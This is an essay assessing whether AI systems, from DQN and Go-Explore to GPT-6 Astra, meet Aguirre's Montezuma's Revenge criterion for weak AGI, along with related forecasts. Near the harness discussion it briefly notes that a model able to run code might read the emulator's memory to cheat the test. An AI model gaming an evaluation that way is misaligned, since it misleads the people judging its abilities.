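DeepMind's DQN, the 2015 program that learned many Atari games from the screen and the score, made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives its score as 0 after 200 million frames. DQN estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally takes a random one, and corrects its estimates based on the result. These corrections are useful in a game like Pong, where points come often, but in Montezuma's Revenge points are so rare that nearly every correction moves an estimate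 toward zero.

This is the problem of sparse reward. According to *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), DQN chooses among 18 actions every four frames. There are 18⁷⁰, or about 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of 70 actions. If only one of them reached the key, random play would almost certainly never find it.

Many different sequences of decisions lead to the key. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, report that a program acting at random finds it once every few hundred thousand decisions, or several hours of play, and gets out of the room once every few million. They conclude that the early failures weren't necessarily failures of exploration. A program also has to learn from finding the key. DQN passes information about a reward back one decision at a time, so a single lucky success has to affect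 the estimates for about 70 earlier decisions in turn, while almost everything else in the program's memory is worth zero. Later programs with better training methods reliably scored about 2,500 without any special method of exploring.

### The 24 rooms

The Atari version has three levels with 24 rooms each, arranged as a pyramid, so Aguirre's "all 24 rooms" must mean the first level. The player starts at the top and finishes in a treasure room at the bottom left, where they have a few seconds to collect jewels before falling into the next level.

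Lintunen and Machado calculate that a player must visit at least 15 of the 24 rooms to finish level one, so up to nine can be skipped. The level contains four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but disappears when used. The player needs one key to leave the first room and two more to open the doors that block the treasure room.

Exploring all 24 rooms is harder than finishing, because the treasure room is one of the 24. A program has to save two keys for the end and make detours that the game doesn't require. It isn't clear whether Aguirre wanted all of this to happen in a single game. Researchers usually count every room that a program enters at any time during training. That is easier, and it seems to fit the word "explore".

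### Counting visits

One remedy for sparse reward is to give the program a bonus for reaching new situations. If it has been in a situation *s* a total of *n*(*s*) times, the bonus can be 1/√*n*(*s*), which is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. But hardly any Atari screen appears twice in exactly the same form. If the skull has moved a little, the program counts the screen as new.

Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind got around this in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) with an estimated count. Their program keeps a statistical model of how probable each screen is, given the screens it has seen. Let *ρ* be the model's probability for a screen just before the program sees it, and *ρ′* the probability just after. If the screen had really appeared *N* times out of *n*, these would be *N*/*n* and (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Solving the two equations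 for *N* gives:

*N* = *ρ*(1 − *ρ′*) / (*ρ′* − *ρ*)

A screen that resembles many earlier ones hardly changes the model, so *ρ′* − *ρ* is tiny, the estimated count is high and the bonus is low. An unfamiliar screen changes the model more, so the bonus is larger.

After 50 million frames, DQN had visited 15 rooms with this bonus and two without it. With the bonus, its average score was 2,461, rising to 3,439 at 100 million frames. The researchers read the player's location from the game's memory, but only to count the rooms. Over the next two years, other methods that learned from the screen alone did about as well, and none did much better.

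### Learning from a demonstration

In 2018 Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI avoided most of the exploration by giving their program a recording of one person playing. They started the program near the end of the recording, where it was only a few correct moves from a reward. Once it could match the person's score from that point, they moved the start a little earlier, and they repeated this until it was playing from the beginning. The program eventually scored 74,500, far more than earlier programs.

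The method is elegant but fits Aguirre's criterion poorly. The recording shows the program where to go, and starting in the middle of a game requires a saved game state, which an Atari's joystick and switches can't restore. Burda and colleagues also say that programs trained on demonstrations could benefit from the game's predictability. Unless researchers add randomness, the same button presses always have the same result, so a program can succeed partly by memorising them.

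Programs that learn from demonstrations don't always get far in the game. *PoE-World* (2025) describes a program that builds a model of the game's rules from a brief demonstration, then uses the model to plan. It got the first key in both the normal game and a rearranged version, and none of the methods compared with it did so in both.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found a simpler way to measure novelty. Their method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The target network, *f*, has random settings that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network, *f̂*, learns to produce the same list for screens that the program has seen. The bonus for reaching a new screen *s*ₜ₊₁ is the squared difference between the two lists:

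*i*ₜ = ‖*f̂*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *f*(*s*ₜ₊₁)‖²

Suppose the target turns a screen into (2, −1). If the predictor has trained on similar screens, it might give (1.9, −1.1), for a bonus of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If it hasn't, it might give (0.5, 1), for a bonus of 1.5² + 2² = 6.25. The numbers have no meaning of their own. The method relies only on the predictor doing badly on screens unlike those it has trained on, and a new room is full of such screens.

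The program learns to maximise the bonus and the game's points combined, so going through a door for the first time earns a large bonus even if the game gives no points for it. The predictor improves with each further visit and the bonus shrinks, so the program does better by moving on to the next unseen room.

An older idea was to reward a program for failing to predict the next screen. Such a program can get stuck in front of anything random, like a television showing static. Burda and colleagues saw a version of this in Montezuma's Revenge. To keep programs from relying on memorised button presses, their emulator randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, a standard precaution known as "sticky actions". A program that had just reached the edge of a room couldn't predict whether the next step would take it across, so it kept going back and forth between two rooms. Random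 network distillation avoids this because the target network always produces the same output for the same screen.

With only the bonus and no points from the game, the program consistently found more than half of the level's rooms, and one run found 21. When it also received points, the best version often found 22. One run visited all 24 and finished the first level once, after 1.6 billion frames.

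The two missing rooms were probably those behind the last pair of locked doors. To reach them, a program has to leave two other doors closed, even though it could open them earlier for an immediate reward. The novelty bonus didn't make up for the lost reward, and the program found the right plan only occasionally. It was better at local exploration. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a skull, presumably because screens from such dangerous moments were still rare in its experience.

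### Go-Explore

A program with a novelty bonus can also lose track of promising places. It uses up the bonus along the way to a distant room, then wanders off elsewhere and has little reason to go back. Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman (2019), in *Go-Explore*, with two further co-authors, dealt with this by making the program remember where it had been:

1. The program keeps an archive of the places it has reached, with a saved game state for each. It shrinks the screen to a small, coarse image and treats screens that then look alike as the same place.
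2. It picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has tried less often.
3. It restores the saved state, so it is back there instantly.
4. It takes random actions from that point and adds any new places to the archive.
5. After many repetitions, a second stage trains a neural network to follow the best routes reliably, even when the emulator adds randomness.

Without any information about the game, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous record. The average rose to over 650,000 after the researchers added code that picked out the player's position, the room and the keys from the screen, which the program used to define places instead of the coarse image. Uber's late 2018 announcement, *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, reported a best score above two million and a run that reached level 159. After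 the third level, the game mostly repeats itself with different timing.

*First return, then explore* (2020, published in Nature in 2021) reported scores well above the human world record of 1.2 million. It introduced a version that learns to travel back to a place instead of restoring a saved state, which is much closer to playing with standard controls. This version learned to lose lives when doing so helped, and it often reached the treasure room with none left. A bug in the emulator then stopped it from advancing, so the researchers had to end each of its games at the first death.

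Aguirre sensibly asked for rooms explored, since a player can score highly without exploring them. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a bug that lets a player earn points indefinitely without going anywhere new. If the player jumps from a rope towards a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points as though it had opened a door. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so the player can fetch it and repeat the jump.

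### Agent57

Go-Explore got its best scores on Montezuma's Revenge with help designed for that game. DeepMind's Agent57 used one method for all 57 games in the standard Atari collection. It learned a range of strategies, some weighted mostly toward novelty and others toward points, and learned which to use as training went on. Part of its novelty bonus came from random network distillation.

Agent57 was the first program to beat the human baseline on every game. In *Atari early*, Katja Grace (2020) of AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, thought this probably settled a question from the group's 2016 survey of researchers. The survey had asked when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. She still had to consider whether the baseline players counted as professional testers and what "game-specific knowledge" meant.

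The baseline for Montezuma's Revenge is 4,753 points. Burda's programs averaged more than that but usually missed some rooms, so beating the baseline is weak evidence that a program explored all 24.

According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play, to beat the baseline on all 57 games. With sticky actions, the improved program in that paper had beaten the baseline on all 57 after 505 million frames, though it may have mastered Montezuma's Revenge sooner.

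### The 100-hour limit

Aguirre's limit of 21.6 million frames equals 100 hours of play at 216,000 frames an hour, so a program's hours of play are its training frames divided by 216,000. Papers sometimes count decisions instead of frames, and a program normally makes one decision every four frames. In a typical experiment by Burda and colleagues, 128 copies of the game each ran for 30,000 stretches of 128 decisions. That is about 492 million decisions, or 1.97 billion frames.

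| Program | Result | Frames | Hours of play | Times the limit | Help beyond the screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN (2015) | 0 points | 200 million | 926 | 9.3 | none |
| DQN with count bonus (2016) | 15 rooms | 50 million | 231 | 2.3 | none |
| Random network distillation (2018), typical experiment | often 22 rooms at best | 1.97 billion | 9,100 | 91 | none |
| Random network distillation (2018), one run | all 24 rooms | 1.6 billion | 7,400 | 74 | none |
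| Agent57 (2020) | above human baseline | nearly 80 billion | 370,000 | 3,700 | none |
| Agent57's successor (2022) | above human baseline | up to 505 million | 2,340 | 23 | none |
| Go-Explore, rerun in 2026 | all 24 rooms in 62% of runs | 42 million (median) | 194 | 1.9 | saved game states |
| Wayfarer (2026) | 4,187 points | 200 million | 926 | 9.3 | none |

One program learned from all 128 of Burda's copies together, so its experience was their total playing time, not the 71 hours that each copy played. Even if the hours were counted per copy, the run that found all 24 rooms would exceed the question's 100-hour limit, because each of its 32 copies played for about 231 hours.

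The Go-Explore figures come from *TopoExplore* (2026), which compares Go-Explore with a new program, also called TopoExplore, over 50 runs each. The new program looks for unvisited places surrounded by visited ones, such as a room whose neighbours it has already entered. This gave it an early lead. It typically reached its fifth room after 690,000 frames, a little over three hours of play, compared with 990,000 for Go-Explore. The lead had faded by two million frames, and over the whole level the two programs were about equal. TopoExplore found all 24 rooms in 60% of runs, at a median of 43 million frames.

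These results come closest to Aguirre's limit. The medians cover only successful runs, half of which were faster, so a few may have finished within 21.6 million frames. But if each of the paper's "frames" is a decision covering four game frames, the typical successful run took nearly 800 hours.

Saved states are the bigger difficulty. A program that restores a saved state near the treasure room spends no frames travelling, while a person has to play through to that point before each attempt. Lobsterzelda's perfect run took about a minute per level, so even a perfect player might spend most of a minute getting there. In real-time play, Go-Explore's 194 hours could easily become a thousand or more. Its search also produces only a recording of successful moves, which the second stage of training turns into a program that can play, so a panel could reasonably decide that the search alone hadn't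 "learned" the game.

Wayfarer, a program Lintunen and Machado introduced in October 2026, is a better example of learning under conditions like Aguirre's. It plays a single copy of the game from the screen, with sticky actions and no saved states. It works out which situations tend to occur close together in time, then practises longer skills that take it from one cluster of situations to another, for instance through a doorway. After less than four hours of play, when it had seen only the first room, it had learned one skill for moving right and down ladders and another for moving left along ropes. Both skills worked in rooms it had never visited and avoided the skulls there.

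This kind of learning might eventually bring the time down, but Wayfarer still averaged slightly less than the human baseline after 926 hours. With a change that stopped its learning from slowing down, it exceeded 7,000 points in the same time, close to the average in Burda's 32-copy experiment after eight times as much play. DQN and several newer programs score roughly zero in 200 million frames. But Lintunen and Machado measured scores, which don't suggest that Wayfarer explored all 24 rooms in its first 100 hours.

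There is no well-documented case of a narrow system passing this test. Random network distillation reached every room using only the screen image, but took 74 times the allowed play time. Go-Explore came within a factor of two of the time limit, but it used saved states, which the criterion probably doesn't allow.

### The forecasts about the game

Question 486, the earlier Metaculus question that Aguirre linked to, closed two months before Burda and colleagues published their results. Its 90 forecasters expected a competent program by about June 2019. In November 2025, Metaculus still listed no outcome and had scheduled the resolution for 2030. This is at most weak evidence that no program had qualified, because Metaculus doesn't always resolve questions promptly.

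Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), question 5460, sets a much stricter limit. It asks when an AI will learn the game in less than 30 minutes, which is 108,000 frames, or half a percent of Aguirre's budget. In November 2025 the question was still open, with 62 forecasters, and their median forecast was 29 April 2026. That date has passed, and none of the trial-and-error programs above comes close to that speed. Even TopoExplore had typically found only five rooms after a little over three hours.

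Forecasters were also too optimistic about scores. In Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021), 35 people predicted the best score that a program without game-specific knowledge would reach by February 2023, and their median was about 1.08 million. Metaculus resolved the question at 43,791, roughly what Go-Explore had achieved four years earlier. The forecasters may have been thinking of the much larger scores that Go-Explore reached with game-specific knowledge, or they may have expected researchers to keep working on the game after headlines said Go-Explore had solved it.

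### Why a full pass wouldn't settle the question

whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes the weakly general AI question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 both showed surprising generality. They did make it much easier to believe that a weakly general system was coming. But GPT-3 missed the threshold on the Winograd schemas, and Agent57 used thousands of times the experience allowed on Montezuma's Revenge. They were also separate systems, and Aguirre requires a unified one.

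The same demand would apply to a future version of Wayfarer that explored all 24 rooms in 50 hours. That would be an impressive result for reinforcement learning and would show that the limit is achievable from scratch, but the program could not read an SAT question or talk to a judge. A run by a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is therefore more relevant to the Metaculus question than anything a specialist program does.

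## Montezuma's Revenge played by general-purpose models

In September 2026, Joey Krug posted a video of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new general-purpose model, playing Montezuma's Revenge through level 3. Astra wasn't built for Atari games, so the run is much closer to what Aguirre asked for than anything Go-Explore or Agent57 did. Krug doubted that it met the question's exact terms, because the game often paused while Astra reasoned.

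A year earlier, hardly anyone who had watched a language model try an Atari game would have expected this.

### Early failures

*Atari-GPT* (Waytowich, White and colleagues, 2024) tested four models that accept images on seven Atari games, though not Montezuma's Revenge. Each model received the current screen, the two before it and an explanation of the controls, and was asked for one action at a time. Each action lasted eight frames, or about an eighth of a second, so a trial of 1,000 actions covered just over two minutes of play. GPT-4o did best, averaging 23% of the human score. At Pong, all four models did worse than a program pressing buttons at random.

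The models were fairly good at naming what was on the screen but much worse at describing where things were in relation to each other. Even the faster ones took two or three seconds to choose an action that lasted an eighth of a second, so the game had to pause while they chose.

Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested GPT-4o on Montezuma's Revenge. They gave it four recent frames and a list of possible actions, and asked which action it would take to beat the game. GPT-4o correctly recognized that it needed the key, but it kept mistiming its moves and scored 0. Sasso and colleagues call this the "knowing-doing gap".

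A model that scores 0 may be a better player than its score suggests. Rainbow, a program that learns by trial and error, also scored 0 after 250,000 steps of training and only 544 points after 25 million. Reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions. If all of them had to be right, a player who made the right decision 95% of the time would reach the key in fewer than 3% of attempts, while one who did so 99% of the time would reach it in about half. Many mistakes in the real game are harmless, so the actual chances are higher. But these figures show how a modest improvement in control could take a player from never reaching the key to reaching it regularly.

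Memory was another weakness. In a simpler experiment, Sasso and colleagues had text-only models search a grid of 25 squares for a hidden reward. Without specific search instructions, the models often returned to squares they had already visited. Revisiting rooms this way in the game's 24-room pyramid would waste a lot of time and probably many lives.

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, came out in January 2025. That month koratkar (2025) tested it on a simplified platform game and later published the results on the site whybyfire. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had helped write the game, and koratkar adjusted the graphics so that Operator could recognise the objects. The player, a black square, had to reach a green circle on the top level using a ladder and a "grapple" for swinging across a level.

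Operator worked out what the hazards were and how to use the grapple with little explanation from the game, but then got stuck on the ladder. After seven minutes it reported that the circle seemed impossible to reach. koratkar told it that it couldn't grapple between levels, then that it had fallen off the ladder, then asked why it kept moving left, but none of this helped. The square climbed too slowly for Operator to see it moving, so Operator concluded that pressing "up" did nothing and tried something else. After koratkar explained this and told it to keep pressing, Operator won in 32 seconds.

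koratkar therefore concluded that Operator satisfied the Montezuma's Revenge criterion "per its original intention". That goes too far, because the user supplied the one fact that Operator couldn't get from the screen, and Aguirre's criterion depends on the ability to get such facts. koratkar also conceded that the graphics and movement of the real game were far beyond Operator. The diagnosis that Operator mostly understood the puzzle but failed because it couldn't see well enough holds up better, and developers can improve a model's vision. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items in screenshots, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for Astra, compared with 76.9% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

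Other researchers got around the gap between knowing what to do and doing it by having the model plan and a second program make the moves. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model assists a planner, and a trained controller carries out the plan. In *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model called Jev picks the next landmark, such as the middle of the room or the key, and a controller trained with random network distillation finds a way to reach it. Both experiments cover only the game's first room. Even if such a pair explored the whole pyramid, the controller would be doing the part GPT-4o couldn't, and a panel would have to decide whether the pair counted as a single system.

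### What Astra's run shows

To finish the first level, a player must save two keys for the doors in front of the treasure room. Programs using random network distillation seldom did this. Astra did, and then completed two more levels, by which point a player has seen nearly everything in the game.

One video can't show how often Astra would succeed. But Aguirre's criterion for Montezuma's Revenge, unlike the Turing test criterion, doesn't include the word "reliably", so a single good run should be enough if it meets the other conditions.

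The run is also easier to believe because it fits with what Astra did elsewhere that month. The best-documented example is a playthrough of Portal, a 3D puzzle game by Valve in which the player escapes from a series of test chambers by opening linked holes in the walls. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an AI enthusiast known as cozyblaze got Astra through the entire game on 5 September. It worked as follows:

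1. A modified version of SourcePauseTool, a program that can freeze the game, held it still.
2. Astra received screenshots and the position of the player's character.
3. Astra reasoned about what to do and sent back a sequence of inputs.
4. The tool unfroze the game, carried out the sequence and froze it again.

Astra made 3,336 calls to these tools. The run would have cost $571 at OpenAI's standard prices, but cozyblaze's $200 subscription covered it. According to tbreak, the run took almost 24 hours, including roughly two hours of active play. That is an average of about two seconds of play per call, followed by a pause of about 24 seconds. Astra had no walkthrough or scripted help, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours*.

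cozyblaze warned against treating the run as a benchmark and said that many problems remained. It still came much sooner than forecasters expected for a similar task. The 18 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) gave a median of July 2029 for an AI winning the sequel on its first run. The sequel is a different game, so Astra's run doesn't settle that question, but the forecast now looks too late.

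Portal is a good comparison for the harness but a weaker one for the gameplay, because most of Portal's difficulty lies in working out what to do, and the player can usually stand still and think. Montezuma's Revenge has a simpler map, but its rolling skulls and disappearing floors require precisely timed jumps.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The web is full of guides to Montezuma's Revenge and to Portal, which came out in 2007, so neither run alone can show whether Astra was learning a game or using what it had already read. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is better evidence because its games were designed to be unfamiliar. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

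ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on a set of games that the foundation doesn't publish in full. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses older parts of a long conversation so the model can still use them.

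| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. Keeping track of what it had already worked out apparently helped more than thinking longer about each move. It also usually cost less, because the model didn't have to repeat that work.

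The Provider Adapter doesn't solve any part of a game. OpenAI describes it as two changed settings that match how people use the model and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The 37-point gap therefore mostly shows that a model's failure may be due to its setup. GPT-4o scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in a setup with four frames and no notes, and it might have scored higher with a better harness.

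The harness also distorts comparisons between models. OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, quoted an estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 30% with the harness Astra used. If that is right, the harness accounts for about 22 points of the 92-point gap, and Astra's lead is still very large.

Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had earlier tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once Astra understood how a game worked, it played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it eventually solved a game.

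Astra played with the help of notes on where objects were, the rules it had found and the steps it still had to take, written in a compact shorthand it invented for each game. In a more elaborate setup where it could run code, it wrote tools, including a route-finder for a maze and a program that predicted where guards would move.

However, these games advance only when the player acts, and the same action always has the same result. They therefore test Astra's ability to work out what to do but not its ability to time a jump.

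Some evidence also suggests that models still struggle with unfamiliar games. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) describes mazes whose mechanisms the researchers could change one at a time. Two recent models solved 18 of 100, and neither solved any maze with a switch in it. They had trouble discovering what an unexplained object was for. This weakness is serious in general but matters less in Montezuma's Revenge, where keys open doors and skulls kill the player.

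### All 24 rooms

The room count is the easiest part of the criterion to check. A player can finish the first level after visiting only 15 rooms, and one trying to win has good reason to skip the rest because each is another chance to die. Playing through level 3 therefore doesn't establish that Astra explored all 24 rooms. Someone would have to check the video against a map, room by room.

If a few rooms are missing, Astra's supporters could reasonably argue that it skipped them by choice, because it must have reached the hardest rooms, behind the last locked doors, to finish the level. But Aguirre wrote "explore all 24 rooms", and a panel shouldn't have to guess what a system would have done. Running Astra again with instructions to enter every room would solve this. If that costs about as much as the Portal run, a hobbyist could afford it.

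### Just the screen and the standard controls

A video shows what happened in the game, but not what the model received. The difference matters because harnesses for game-playing models vary enormously.

The Pac-Man experiment in *Where It Breaks* (2026) is at one extreme. At one stage, the harness read the game's internal state, then drew up and checked possible strategies. The model looked at the screen and picked a strategy, and the harness carried it out. A model could do well at this with little ability to steer Pac-Man on its own.

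| Experiment | What the model received | What the model chose | What other software did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, Montezuma's Revenge | four frames and a list of actions | every action | pressed the buttons |
| Jev, first room of Montezuma's Revenge | positions taken from the image, landmarks and rules | the next landmark | processed the image and chose the moves |
| Pac-Man experiment | a screenshot and a list of strategies | one strategy | wrote, checked and carried out the strategies |
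| Astra, Portal | screenshots and the player's position | sequences of inputs | paused the game and entered the inputs |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | the state of the game and its own notes | every action | passed its notes along |

By Aguirre's wording, the Portal harness would fail because it supplies the player's position. Panama Joe is visible on screen, but locating him precisely is part of the test. Waytowich and colleagues' models were weakest at judging where things were, and Operator got stuck on the ladder because it couldn't tell that it was moving. Krug's harness meets this condition if it sent Astra only screenshots, but not if it also sent coordinates or a map read from the game's memory. The harness code or a log of what the model received would show which it sent.

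The controls should be less of a problem. A model that sends instructions such as "hold the joystick right for 20 frames, then jump" is still playing with the joystick, even if it sends several at once. A command like "go to the ladder" is different, because another program has to work out the joystick movements.

Notes and maps are fine if the model makes them itself. A person may draw a map while playing, and when Astra writes its own route-finder, the planning is still Astra's work. But a model that can run code might also find a way to read the emulator's memory, so a careful test would keep the model's code separate from the emulator.

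Researchers can measure how much a harness contributes by switching parts of it off. *lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) includes a harness for six games, with separate perception, memory and reasoning modules that can be switched on and off. Doing the same with Montezuma's Revenge would show whether Astra still gets through the level with only the screen and its own notes.

### Paused time and the 100-hour limit

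There is a decent case for Krug's doubt, which comes from the phrase "real-time play". The Atari 2600 has no pause button, so a person has a fraction of a second to react to a skull, whereas a model that can freeze the game may take half a minute to plan the same jump. Pauses make the game depend less on timing and more on planning. The programs that learned by trial and error benefit less from them because their networks are small enough to choose an action almost instantly.

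The better reading, though, is that pauses don't count. Aguirre asked for "the equivalent of" less than 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests measuring a system's experience in game time rather than clock time. This also keeps the test from being too easy for trial-and-error programs, which run the game much faster than real time. If only clock time mattered, a lab could fit years of play into 100 hours by using more computers. It would be inconsistent to count game time when the game runs fast and clock time when it runs slowly. The emulators in these experiments also normally wait for the program to choose an action before they move on, so a strict rule against waiting would disqualify most Atari research.

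Even if paused time counted, Astra might well stay within the limit, depending on how long it thinks and how much it plays between pauses.

| Pattern of play | Pause | Play between pauses | Active play in 100 hours, with pauses counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest models in 2024 | 2 seconds | 0.13 seconds | about 6 hours |
| Astra in Portal | about 24 seconds | about 2 seconds | about 8 hours |
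| Portal's pauses, but a decision every eight frames | about 24 seconds | 0.13 seconds | about 34 minutes |

Lobsterzelda's perfect run through all three levels took three minutes, so eight hours leaves plenty of time for mistakes. Thirty-four minutes would be tight for a player who dies often. Montezuma's Revenge probably needs more frequent decisions than Portal near a skull and less frequent ones on a ladder, so the true figure is likely to be between thirty-four minutes and eight hours.

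Pauses could matter more for the separate Metaculus question about learning the game in under 30 minutes. At the pace of the Portal run, half an hour of play takes about six hours of real time.

### Learning the game or already knowing it

Astra's training data almost certainly included text about Montezuma's Revenge. The map never changes, and a good walkthrough gives the order of the rooms and which doors to leave closed. The best argument against the run is that the 100-hour limit was meant to measure how quickly a system learns. If a model learned the route in training, it did much of its learning before the 100 hours began, so the limit measures very little about its learning speed.

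But Aguirre didn't forbid prior knowledge of the game, even though his SAT criterion originally limited how many exams a system could train on. Other question writers have explicitly ruled out such knowledge. The 2016 survey question that Grace discussed, for example, allowed "no game specific knowledge".

Reading about the game isn't enough to play it, either. GPT-4o identified that it needed the key but never got it. If Astra read that the player should climb down the ladder and jump over the skull, it still had to learn how far Panama Joe jumps and how long a fall he survives. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can quickly learn rules like these within a game. It learns by keeping notes and reasoning about what happened, without any change to the network. This is unusual by the standards of 2020, but it seems to fit the ordinary meaning of "learning".

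The run probably satisfies "learn" on a natural reading, though a panel that took the 100-hour limit as a test of learning from scratch could decide otherwise. Testing Astra on a pyramid with the rooms, keys and doors rearranged would help show whether it had memorised a route. PoE-World tested its program on a rearranged version of the game as well as the original. If Astra explored the new layout about as quickly as the old one, its success could hardly have come from memorisation. If it got lost, it had probably relied heavily on walkthroughs.

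## Has one system met all four tests?

Before Astra's run, people who thought the question was almost settled said that only the Atari game was left. Ethan Mollick posted a scorecard on 14 February 2026 that, according to Blockchain.News, listed GPT-4.5 as having passed the equivalent of a Loebner test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. Mollick returned to the list on 10 March, citing a post by the researcher Stefan Schubert. He noted that, oddly, forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026).

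With Astra added, every test has a system beside it.

| Test | System credited | What it did | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 | beat a real person in 73% of five-minute games | well-informed judges and longer conversations |
| Winograd schemas | GPT-3 | 88.6% on the original sentences, 77.7% on WinoGrande | a passing score |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | scored 700 | a run from images of the exam pages alone |
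| Montezuma's Revenge | GPT-6 Astra (since September) | played through level 3 | a count of the rooms and a record of what the harness sent |

GPT-3 shouldn't be on the list, but PaLM 2 can replace it, having scored 90.9% on WinoGrande. A more serious problem is that the list names four systems, but Aguirre asked for one. The headline of Blockchain.News's February report described GPT-4.5 as nearing the "weakly general AI" milestone, although GPT-4.5 had achieved only one of the three passes.

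### From four systems to one

Getting from four systems to one takes a further argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Some model has passed each of the other three tests.
2. Newer general-purpose models can do whatever older ones could.
3. Astra, a newer model, has also played Montezuma's Revenge well enough to pass.
4. So Astra can pass all four tests.
5. The question therefore already has an answer.

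Newer models can very plausibly still do what older ones could on the SAT. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and that it has helped solve long-standing open problems. It would be surprising if such a model couldn't get two-thirds of an SAT right.

Newer models don't always score higher on Winograd schemas. Claude 3 Opus came out ten months after PaLM 2 but scored slightly lower on WinoGrande. Astra is so much stronger than either that it would probably pass, although errors in the answer key leave little room to score above the threshold.

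The argument that newer models inherit older models' abilities is weakest for the Turing test. Developers want models to be helpful and knowledgeable, but those qualities often give a model away to a judge. GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.5 with the same persona prompt, though its games were longer and had different judges, so there is no sign that newer models pass for human more easily.

One system also has to pass all four tests, so "probably" on each of them is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster gives Astra a 98% chance on the SAT, 95% on Winograd schemas, 75% on the game under fair conditions and 60% on a Turing test with informed judges. If the four chances are independent, the chance of passing everything is:

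0.98 × 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.60 ≈ 42%

The chances are probably not independent, because a model that does well on one test is more likely to do well on another. But the total can't exceed 60%, the chance on the hardest test. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show where new evidence would matter most. If the chances were independent, certainty about the SAT would add less than one percentage point to the total, while raising the chance of passing the Turing test to 90% would add 21.

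### "Could pass" and "was shown to pass"

Even if Astra could pass all four tests, that wouldn't settle the question, because its title includes the words "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Under Aguirre's rules, an ability that hasn't been publicly tested counts only if the developers vouch for it, so a post on X from Mollick wouldn't be enough, even if he is right about what the models can do.

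Traders on Manifold ran into the same difficulty with a looser version of the question, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* One of them asked what would happen if nobody had tried the Loebner test but industry experts thought an existing system would pass. The market's creator replied that the answer would be "yes" if the creator believed a system was weak AGI and most industry experts agreed. The creator expected to believe this by the deadline but was betting on "no" because the experts probably wouldn't agree.

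That is a perfectly consistent position. It is also a good warning against reading a forecast about a ruling as a forecast about ability.

### Astra as a unified system

The requirement for a unified system is probably a smaller obstacle than the Turing test, since Astra is one general-purpose model that can read images, hold a conversation and play games. Its notes on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games are close to the progress reports Aguirre gave as an example.

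Prompts raise a slightly harder issue, because nobody would give a model the same persona for the SAT as for a Loebner conversation, such as that of a 19-year-old who loves slang. If the network is the same, though, this looks like one system with two sets of instructions, much as an actor who takes an exam is still one person. The persona does have to hide some of the abilities that the other tests reward. If a Loebner judge asks an algebra question in the middle of a conversation, a quick, flawless solution may reveal that the judge is talking to a machine.

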